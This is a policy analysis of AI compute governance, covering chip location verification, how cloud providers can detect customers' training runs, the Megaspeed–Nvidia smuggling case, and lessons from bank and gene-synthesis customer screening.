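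The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, adds that location checks could increase sales, because without them officials must choose between refusing exports to countries where smugglers operate and approving exports that may end up in China. The June text partly supports this argument, since it would have the Secretary recommend looser export rules for chips with the checks.

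The Center also claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which overstates the June text. That text does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing, but it also does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring them under another law, and it preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers. The Secretary would also have to study possible "enhancements", including methods of preventing unauthorised use, within two years of enactment and then once a year for three years.

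Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to fear that a narrow function will be expanded. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggested that regulators might lock or slow down chips in restricted places if chips acquired the necessary controls. Foster now plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips. Publishing the code would let buyers see what their chips can do today, but the next firmware update could add new functions. A more convincing safeguard would put the location function in a separate circuit with no connection to the controls that halt the chip, and give owners the right to refuse updates that add new powers.

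## Can a provider tell what a customer is computing?

Location checks and licences control where a chip is and whether it runs, but they don't reveal what it is computing. A cloud provider can find out more easily, because it runs the building, the network and usually some of the software. How much it needs to find out depends on whether the rule it is applying concerns the amount of computation, its kind (training, inference or something other than AI) or its purpose.

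The US proposal of January 2024 combined the kind, amount and purpose of computation. The Department of Commerce (2024) wanted providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large model with capabilities that someone could use for cyberattacks. Training is a kind of computation, the model's size indicates the amount, and asking about those capabilities comes close to asking about purpose. Providers can measure the amount well and can usually recognise the kind, at least when the customer isn't hiding it, but they can rarely observe the purpose.

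### What a provider sees without opening files

Providers keep billing records, and they often also record how customers' clusters behave in order to improve their services. Heim and colleagues learned this from interviews with six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

| Signal | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Name, owners and payment | Who is responsible for the account, if the documents are genuine | What the customer runs |
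| Number and type of chips, the links between them, and hours rented | The most computation the customer could have done, and whether the cluster suits large training runs | Whether the customer ran one large job or many small ones |
| Network traffic | Which machines work together, and whether they serve outside users | The content of encrypted messages |
| Power draw | Whether the chips are busy, and often whether they follow the regular cycle of training | The exact number of operations |
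| Chip counters (readings of activity, memory use, temperature and so on) | How hard each chip is working, and often whether it is training a model | What the model is learning, or why |

Providers do not normally inspect the customer's code, training data or settings. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), which several trade bodies signed, objected to the US proposal partly because providers "do not readily have access" to information such as customers' AI training practices. That is a fair objection to questions about training data or safety tests, but a poor one to questions about how many chips the customer used and for how long.

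A provider sees less when it rents out "bare metal", meaning whole servers on which the customer controls all the software. It then has difficulty collecting data from chip counters, according to Heim and colleagues. The provider still controls the network and knows how many machines it has rented out.

### Measuring the amount

A provider's billing records set an upper limit on the size of any job. Suppose a customer rents 6,000 H100s for 90 days. Even if every chip ran at its peak speed the whole time, on the 8-bit numbers it processes fastest, the total would be:

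6,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 9.2 × 10^25 operations

The customer therefore can't have trained a model with 10^26 operations on those machines, and the provider doesn't need to investigate further. If the limit were above 10^26, the provider would know only that such a run was possible. Chip counters can narrow the estimate by measuring how heavily the customer used the chips.

A regulator may not trust the billing records of a provider that is also the developer. An outside inspector could meter the power supply instead, but power is a poor measure of computation. The energy an operation uses depends on the format of the numbers, the data and the chip's settings, so a few energy-intensive operations can draw as much power as many operations that use less energy.

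*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computation a power record could fail to rule out. In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 116% of the most the machine could have done in the number format its operator declared. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. With much more information, including the results of re-running the declared work, the figure falls to 5.9%.

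### Telling training from other work

When a developer trains a large model, thousands of chips work through each step together, pausing about once a second to exchange results. Training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same text, because the chips must also work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust it. The load is also steady. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training jobs that keep thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days or months.

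Inference load depends on what users ask for and when, and fewer chips need to work in sync than in training. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which operators could have safely added about 21% more load to servers running inference, because their peaks seldom coincided. They could have added only about 3% to servers running training, because the chips all peaked together.

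Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, explain how a provider could use these differences. The Singapore start-up, for example, wanted 30,000 linked chips for what it called a customer-service chatbot. If the chips were running a chatbot, they would constantly send short messages to many outside addresses, and traffic would probably fall at night. If they were training a model, there would be little outside traffic, and activity would rise and fall together across thousands of chips.

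Scientific simulations usually need more precise numbers than AI does, so counters that record number formats can help to tell the two apart. Heim and Egan report that Amazon and other providers already detect cryptocurrency mining through the software that divides a server among customers. They cite this as evidence that detecting a type of job is possible, although large training runs would need different methods.

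The distinction between training and inference may not remain useful for regulators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that developers can increasingly improve a model's results by using more computation when it answers, or by adapting a finished model. A rule that covered only the original training run would miss both kinds of improvement.

### Three tests from 2026

Earlier research had separated types of AI job with about 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues warned that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used a wider range of hardware, with 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the B200. They read nine counters once a second. Of the runs, 867 were training, and the rest were inference or non-AI work such as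 simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

The classifier (a program that sorts jobs into categories) used 30 seconds of readings at a time and correctly determined whether a chip was training 98.2% of the time. It missed 1.1% of the training and wrongly labeled 3.06% of the other work as training.

Rahman and Tajdari also disguised nearly half of the training runs. The classifier recognised 95.2% of disguised training on average when the type of disguise was new to it. The rate fell to between 43% and 87% when they designed the disguise by studying an earlier version of the classifier. Training spread over several chips was easier to catch, with at least 99.6% recognised, which is encouraging because large models need many chips. But none of the runs used more than eight chips, so the results give little direct evidence about a cluster of 30,000.

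The counter readings must also be genuine. A customer on an ordinary rented server can't alter them, because the provider controls the underlying system. But a data-centre owner could alter them to hide its own training, so a regulator would need chips that sign their readings, much as they sign reports of their firmware.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe clamped around the power cables of one H200 instead of the counters. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

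They then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. It caught three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an added rule. The owner can't forge these readings in software, but somebody has to install and guard the probes.

A single power meter for a whole data centre would be much simpler. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a method that looks for the once-a-second cycle that training produces in power use, even when the cycle's speed drifts. In five-minute samples, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Only one of the eight disguises they tested often hid training, and the method still caught at least 87% of those runs within a day.

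In a small experiment, the most effective form of that disguise needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model. Heim and Egan estimated in 2023 that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $350 million. If hiding a run of that size took the same proportion of extra computation, it would add about $325 million. However, the experiment used a tiny model and simulated power data. Some innocent work, such as running a model on a large batch of documents, may also produce a regular cycle.

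These results are strong evidence that providers can recognise ordinary training, but weaker evidence that they can detect it when a customer is determined to hide it. All three tests need repeating on large commercial clusters.

### Why a 1% false-alarm rate matters

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the jobs it flags if forbidden jobs are rare. Suppose customers describe 10,000 jobs a year as something other than training, and 10 of them are really undeclared training runs. A classifier that never misses one, but has a 1% false-alarm rate, would flag all 10. It would also flag about 100 of the 9,990 honest jobs:

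10 ÷ (10 + 100) ≈ 9%

Ten of every 11 flags would therefore be false. At Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06%, the classifier would flag about 306 of 10,000 honest jobs, and only one flag in 32 would be correct. In their own test, 97% of flags were correct because well over half of the runs really were training.

Frequent testing produces more false alarms. A data centre tested every five minutes is tested 288 times a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day even if it never trained a model. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results over a whole day. Only 3 of 2,000 simulated days without training then triggered an alarm.

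Providers can reduce the problem further by checking the amount of computation first and running the classifier only on jobs large enough for the rule to apply. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 jobs are that large, including the 10 undeclared training runs. With the same classifier, the provider now tests 90 honest jobs and expects about one false alarm, so 10 of its 11 flags are correct.

Heim and colleagues propose a similar first step, in which the provider identifies the few hardware configurations that can train the most advanced models and checks only the customers who use them. Even then, a flag is a good reason to ask the customer for an explanation, but not to close its account.

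### Jobs divided among providers

A provider can fairly easily connect the parts of a job that runs across its own data centres, but a job that a customer splits among several providers is harder to recognise. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that newer training methods, which need less communication between sites, make it significantly more feasible to split jobs this way, though it is uncertain how often anyone will try.

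Better classifiers would help with this only if each provider could recognise its share of the work as training and somebody could combine the shares. Heim and Egan suggest that the US government collect figures every six months on how much computing power American providers rent to each region, including to customers below the reporting threshold. These figures could reveal an unusual increase, but they wouldn't identify the customer responsible.

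### Purpose

None of these signals shows why a customer is running a computation. Training a model to design vaccines might use the same chips for the same time, and draw the same power, as training one to design toxins. The three tests of 2026 covered only whether a job was training, inference or something else.

Evidence of purpose usually comes from people and documents, such as the business records that Microsoft's investigators used in the Unit 8200 case.

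Training data can sometimes reveal what a customer is computing. Executive Order 14110 had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A provider could not have checked compliance from the bill or the power draw, but might have if the customer could prove what data it had used.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing makes it impossible, or at least very difficult, for a provider to read a customer's work. The customer first obtains a signed report showing that the machine has genuine hardware and approved software, then sends it encrypted data and the decryption key. The machine decrypts the data only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the provider's staff and software can't read.

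*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that confidential computing protects the model and the data in memory and on the links between chips. With suitable settings, inference ran almost as fast with this protection as without it. The technology is already on sale, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud documents support for confidential machines with H100s.

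A provider could not read the prompts, code or training data on a machine that uses confidential computing. But it would still know who had rented the machine, for how long and along with how many other machines, and it could still measure power use and traffic volume from outside. Confidential computing therefore does little to prevent a provider from enforcing a limit on the amount of computation, though it makes a ban on particular content much harder to enforce.

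### Proving a fact without revealing the work

The same technology can let a customer answer a question without handing over its files. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a company trained a model on DNA sequences. The company and the regulator agree on a checking program, which runs inside the protected area, examines the training data and releases only a signed "yes" or "no". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes how customers can use protected areas in this way to prove claims to providers or regulators. The program also has the harder task of confirming that the company used the same data to train the model.

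Zero-knowledge proofs, an alternative that relies on mathematics, let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) lists zero-knowledge proofs and protected hardware as the two main ways to verify cloud computation without exposing its details. Its own method divides a job into blocks that protected hardware can replay and check one at a time. It was designed to let customers check that a provider has done the work they paid for, but a similar approach could help a provider check a customer.

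*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a simpler check, in which an inspector re-runs randomly chosen parts of a declared job and compares the results. If a fraction *f* of the parts is false and the inspector re-runs *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false part is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 10% of the parts of a declared job are false, checking 30 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false part. Sampling can show that the declared job ran, but it can't rule out other jobs, so the inspector also has to compare the computation the declared job needed with the amount billed. If a customer paid for 10^26 operations and its declared jobs account for only 6 × 10^25, it still has to explain the other 4 × 10^25.

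Future chips could produce such evidence automatically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips keep receipts for the operations they perform, and that software on the device turn them into a simple statement for the inspector. The design still has open problems, including how to make sure the receipts don't leave out hidden work.

Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that proofs about detailed properties of a job had not yet been fully tested in commercial use. Until they are, lawmakers would be unwise to require them from every large customer, but could reasonably let a customer offer one instead of opening its records to an inspector.

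### What this means for each position

Opponents of policing by providers are largely right that a provider can't tell what a customer's computation is for, but wrong that it can't tell how much computation the customer uses. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition proposed relying on customers' own word. That is reasonable for facts a provider can't check, but not for the size of a training run, which the provider can compare with what it billed the customer.

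Providers' own acceptable-use policies are hard to enforce because they mostly forbid purposes, such as unlawful surveillance. A policy that required customers to declare large training runs would be easier to enforce.

The evidence gives most support to legal duties that start with a threshold and a customer's declaration, because the provider can then check the declaration against data it already holds. It gives much less support to a law requiring providers to report every job a classifier flags.

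The main criterion in the November 2026 export rule is also practical, because it depends on the chips and the customer's parent company. The exemption for commercial recommender systems is harder to apply, since none of the three tests involved distinguishing a model that ranks videos from one that writes text.

These signals could help a court decide what a provider should have noticed. A provider would have little excuse for missing 30,000 chips working together on a training run when the customer had said it was running a chatbot, but it would be unfair to expect the provider to recognise a small job that produced malware. If confidential computing prevented the provider from reading the customer's code, it would have a good defence for not doing so, but a weak one for ignoring its own billing records.

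Controls built into chips add little when an independent provider rents machines to a customer, because the provider can already count the chips and, except on bare metal, read their counters. They matter more when a regulator doubts the data centre's owner, whether that is an American developer training its own models or a foreign buyer that has promised to keep certain users out.

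## Do firms police their customers better under law than by choice?

A provider that can recognise a suspicious customer may still prefer to keep that customer's business. Nobody seems to have compared cloud companies that check customers under a legal duty with similar companies that check them voluntarily, so the evidence must come from other industries. Chip sellers ran their own checks under a loosely enforced export law. Banks must check their customers by law, while companies that make DNA to order began checking theirs voluntarily.

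### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, in 2023. Nvidia approved it within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Four days is very little time to find out who owns a new company and who its customers will be.

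Internal records reviewed by Reuters list about $13.3 billion of Megaspeed agreements from 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). That total overstates the business because it includes loans, deposits and overlapping entries. The records repeatedly list Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, as a customer. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, made some of its largest purchases from Aivres, which also supplied the racks in the Jakarta deal.

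Speedmatrix's largest orders were for about 6,500 servers with H100 or H200 chips and 249 modules of the newer GB300. If each server held eight chips and each module was a rack of 72, these orders totalled about 70,000 chips. Reuters could not establish which orders suppliers filled, who used the equipment or whether anyone obtained the necessary licences.

Renting chips in Malaysia to Alibaba may have been legal before November 2026, for the same reasons as the Jakarta deal, but moving them to China without a licence was illegal. Criminal liability therefore depends on whether the chips stayed where Megaspeed said they were.

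The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month, American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang.

Nvidia calls its block on Megaspeed voluntary. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List or the subject of an "is informed" letter at the time. Such a letter tells a seller that it needs a licence for a particular customer. Nvidia did more than any specific order required, but it acted a month after investigators asked for its records, so the block is weak evidence of what a company does without government pressure.

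Even the date of the block is disputed. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told Congress that he ordered it in October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

Whichever date is correct, Megaspeed still received chips after the block. Malaysian trade records show that it imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Reuters records show an $804 million order for the 249 GB300 modules in July 2025, a month after the block that Nvidia describes. At 72 chips per module, both sets of records give a price of about $44,850 a chip, so they probably describe mostly the same goods.

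Teter may have given the explanation when he indicated that Nvidia might not have mentioned the block to the server makers that distribute its products in South-East Asia. A supplier's private blacklist has little effect on a customer that buys through somebody else.

Nvidia's checks on chips it had already sold were also poor. Bloomberg found that Nvidia had undercounted the chips Megaspeed bought through hardware partners by 50,000. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia said its inventory checks had found everything in place. A month later it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed equipment.

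In early 2026, Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request and found empty racks and no AI chips (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). The empty racks are consistent with smuggling, but the chips may also never have arrived.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a conflict of interest. He told the Senate Banking Committee that he had an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, from late 2024 until early 2026, according to Bomey and Curi (2026), in *Jensen Huang testimony*. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies the espionage claims, and Huang said he did not believe she was a spy.

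Two days earlier, Huang had told House investigators that he could not recall how many chips Nvidia sold to Megaspeed, what checks it made or why it stopped, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority chose these extracts from an interview of at least 11 hours, so they may not be a fair sample. Even an honest compliance department would find it hard to refuse a large customer with a personal connection to the chief executive.

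### How the government handled the same customer

The government took a long time to act even though it had a law, investigators and an early suspicion. In August 2025 Teter emailed the agents investigating Megaspeed and mentioned that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had allowed him to contact them. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce then stopped its investigation and the case moved to the Justice Department. A Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler had instructed the agents to follow the rules. The departments' joint statement says that the Justice Department took the lead after the June inspection and does not mention Teter's emails.

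Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Nvidia says it had blocked the company 17 months earlier. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not find that any took place. The listing also covers six other companies, including Speedmatrix and Apex.

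The listing came late, but it applied much more widely than Nvidia's block. It requires a licence for everything covered by the export regulations, whoever sells it, and Commerce refuses applications by default. This requirement binds Aivres, which could ignore a list kept by Nvidia's sales department. The data-centre owner DayOne cut its ties with Speedmatrix only after the listing.

By early December, no one had proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, but that does not establish who supplied them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and he told the Senate that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said Jensen Huang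 had accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. On 8 December the Justice Department linked Megaspeed to a multibillion-dollar smuggling scheme, according to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026).

Nvidia's reputation did suffer. Its board opened an investigation in November, and Huang lost his job for about 11 days before the board reinstated him under pressure from President Trump, investors and employees. This happened after the affair was publicized, long after the customer had first attracted suspicion.

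### Other diversion cases

In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two others with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. Fortune (2026) reported that the servers were worth about $2.5 billion and allegedly passed through an unnamed company in South-East Asia. Prosecutors say about $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025, according to Converge Digest. One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself, though it had broken export rules before.

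Also in October, authorities arrested the head of a California technology company in a case involving $300 million of Nvidia servers (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). By mid-November, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations.

Prosecutions reveal only the schemes that investigators found. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate had to rely on press reports, resellers' advertisements and similar traces. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for several clusters the size of INF Tech's.

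Export law already prohibited the diversion in these cases, so they test self-policing and weak enforcement together and can't show that chip companies fail when governments leave them alone. The law punished sellers mainly for what they knew, and the people responsible for finding out could require a lot of evidence before suspecting diversion. Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. At the GB300 price above, 50 chips would cost about $2.2 million.

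Teter also said he had shown Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, draft American security conditions for selling H200 chips to China, and had passed their edits back to the American government. The conditions were meant to restrain these customers, although consulting customers about a rule is normal.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether American companies could handle such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Banks have been under something close to perpetual oversight for decades.

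### Banks and compulsory checks

Besides checking identities, American banks must watch for unusual transactions and send suspicious-activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. They are not allowed to tell the customer about a report. FinCEN received about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year, some of them from casinos and other businesses with similar duties. The law has made banks do much checking that few would do voluntarily.

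The cost of compliance depends on the size of the bank. The US Government Accountability Office (2020), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the 11 banks it studied each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million on compliance in 2018. The spending was about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and less than 1% at the three largest.

Most of the alerts that banks review do not lead to an inquiry from law enforcement. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports, and at the median bank only 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry. Together, these figures suggest roughly one inquiry for every 600 alerts. The true rate of use is probably higher, since the Institute wants lighter rules and investigators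 can use a report without contacting the bank.

Critics of the anti-money-laundering system point to how little criminal money it stops. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (2011) estimated that authorities seize less than 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of the money laundered through the financial system. Pol (2020), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, put the effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1% and calculated that compliance cost more than a hundred times the sums recovered.

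Defenders reply that seizures are the wrong measure because they don't show whether identity checks deter criminals from using banks or make laundering more expensive. Bank reports also help solve crimes. The Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies and estimated that more than 72% had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

*Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?* (Levi, Reuter and Halliday, 2018) argues that governments have never collected the information needed to answer this question. That seems right, because nobody knows how much money criminals would launder if banks made no checks, and even the present total is a rough guess. The seizure figures show that compulsory reporting has deprived criminals of little of their money, but not that it is useless.

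Large penalties suggest that a legal duty alone doesn't make a bank careful. HSBC paid about $1.9 billion in 2012 after failing to stop at least $881 million of drug money. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and paid about $3 billion. Prosecutors said its automated system had not monitored 92% of its transaction volume, worth $18.3 trillion, over about six years, and that three laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts in that time. The bank had been holding down its compliance budget. The law did at least allow prosecutors to penalize both banks, whereas Microsoft's own rules gave nobody the power to penalize the company in the Unit 8200 case.

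Some lawful customers are delayed or refused. *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (Eckert, Guinane and Hall, 2017) found that about two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with their banks. Most of the trouble was delay, extra cost or paperwork, but about one in ten charities said a bank had refused to open an account. The charities reported these problems themselves, and a bank may turn away a small customer simply because the account earns little. Still, a charity that sends money to a war zone is expensive to check and brings in few fees, so fear of penalties gives a bank good reason to refuse it.

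The closest thing to a comparison between legally required and voluntary customer checks comes from a study of firms that set up companies for clients. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to such firms in over 180 countries, asking for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the international standard more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

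The poor results of American firms support the case for legal duties, since American states did not then require them to identify a company's real owners. But British firms did have this duty, so supervision may be a better explanation. Many tax havens had come under heavy foreign pressure to license and inspect such firms. The study measured only replies to emails, and some firms might have asked for documents later.

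### DNA companies and voluntary screening

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to customers' specifications, mostly for ordinary research. Someone could use the DNA to build a dangerous virus or toxin, so many companies compare each order with a database of harmful sequences and check who is buying. Several leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure. The US government published voluntary guidance the following year.

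The consortium has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. That is an impressive share for a voluntary scheme, given that screening costs money and a company may lose orders by asking questions. But the estimate is the consortium's own, and a malicious buyer needs only one company from the other 20%.

Membership also doesn't guarantee that screening works. In 2024, with the FBI's knowledge, Edison, Toner and Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent 38 companies disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous historical virus, and 36 shipped the pieces. The test was demanding because the researchers were experts trying to avoid detection, and no company broke the law by filling an order. But a careful attacker would also try to avoid detection, and the result suggests that a company can follow a screening procedure conscientiously and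 still fail to stop such an attacker.

In a later test, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign harmful proteins and found that several companies' screening software missed many of the new versions (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*). Software suppliers then worked with the researchers on an update that caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. The test was done on computers, with no physical orders. It shows that a voluntary network can fix a known weakness quickly if its members take part.

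Governments have been moving towards compulsory screening, though not steadily. A US framework of April 2024 would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen their orders, which would have rewarded screening without regulating every seller. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. His administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for enforcement in place of companies' own assurances.

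The European Commission proposed legal screening duties in its Biotech Act in December 2025. In January 2026 the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have the US Commerce Department require screening.

None of this shows how well compulsory screening would work. A law would require screening from companies that do not do it now, but it would not by itself have caught the disguised orders that consortium members missed. To catch such orders, regulators would have to set a standard for detection and test companies against it.

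### What carries over to compute

Compute providers differ from banks and DNA companies in ways that affect how easily they can check customers and how willing they are to do it.

| | Banks | Gene-synthesis companies | Providers of large AI clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Thousands in the US alone | Dozens | A few very large firms and a growing number of small ones |
| Typical customer | Household or business | Laboratory | Company spending millions of dollars |
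| Time available for a check | Often seconds for a payment | Days | Weeks or months |
| Experience of misuse | Decades of criminal cases | Lists of dangerous organisms and toxins | Smuggling cases, but very few involving dangerous training |

Compute providers could avoid the banks' flood of alerts because they have few large customers. A provider with 50 customers above a high threshold could assign someone to study each of them. The US proposal of January 2024 set no threshold for its identity checks, so it would have repeated more of the banks' problems than necessary.

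The provider also has time to act. About four months passed between Megaspeed's $804 million order and the imports that probably fulfilled it. Nvidia, Aivres or the Commerce Department could have stopped the shipment at any point in those months without interrupting a service already in use.

Large customers are harder to refuse, however. A DNA company that rejects a suspicious order usually loses only a small sale, which may be one reason voluntary screening spread so widely. Nvidia, by contrast, stood to lose its largest customer in South-East Asia. Voluntary screening by DNA companies is therefore a poor guide to how compute providers would behave by choice. A legal duty matters more when one doubtful contract is worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

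Having few compute providers helps less than it might, because new ones are easy to create. Megaspeed was a compute provider, and it grew from nothing to billions of dollars in recorded agreements within about two years. A law that made providers check their customers would have relied on Megaspeed to check Alibaba. The November 2026 rule partly avoids this problem by also making chip exporters investigate the data centres they supply.

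Compute providers know much less than banks or DNA companies about what to look for. A bank can learn from thousands of convictions, and a DNA company can compare an order with a list of known dangers, but no comparable list exists for training runs. Providers have experience of chip diversion, and the warning signs in the Megaspeed case were ordinary: a new company with enormous orders, inventory discrepancies and data-centre operators who had never seen the equipment. Duties concerning a customer's identity and the location of its chips can draw on that experience, but a duty to recognise dangerous models would have much less to draw on.

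Regulators could test compute providers by posing as suspicious customers, as researchers did with company-formation firms and DNA suppliers. Those tests produced the most informative evidence about both industries. An agency could request thousands of chips for a new company with hidden owners and an implausible business plan, record which providers ask questions, and cancel before receiving any chips. The test would cost very little compared with the contracts involved. Running it before and after a legal duty took effect would also measure, for the first time, how much the law changed providers' behavior.

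## Where the computation goes when providers are made responsible, and who gains

Even if a law made every American provider careful, a refused customer might still run the same computation by renting from a foreign provider or building its own data centre. A Chinese customer could also use Chinese or smuggled chips. Heim and colleagues thought their scheme could succeed only if many countries adopted it, because AI work would otherwise move to places with less oversight.

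Most of the evidence comes from US export controls on China, which target a nationality rather than a dangerous kind of training, but it still shows how easily large customers can move. According to TechSpot, Chinese labs shifted steadily to data centres abroad after the United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025. There they could rent chips such as the H100, which is much faster for training than the H20.

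The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Chinese technology group Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 to rent 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. It adds that Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

### How much Chinese firms rent

Based on press reports of particular deals, King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies remotely rent at least 670,000 H100-equivalents of compute (the number of H100s with the same peak speed). IAPS uses the 670,000 figure and says this would raise China's access to advanced AI compute by about 60%.

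King estimates that Chinese companies could in theory rent at most about 9 million H100-equivalents. King starts with the 20 million that chip companies sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025, then subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that don't run clouds, and the capacity that leading American labs use. King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate.

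ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a median estimate of 1,026,000, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate comes from a simulation that combined known clusters, such as INF Tech's, with guesses about less certain projects and an allowance for undiscovered ones. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports a similar estimate of 1 million for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The Institute expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but published that forecast before the November rule.

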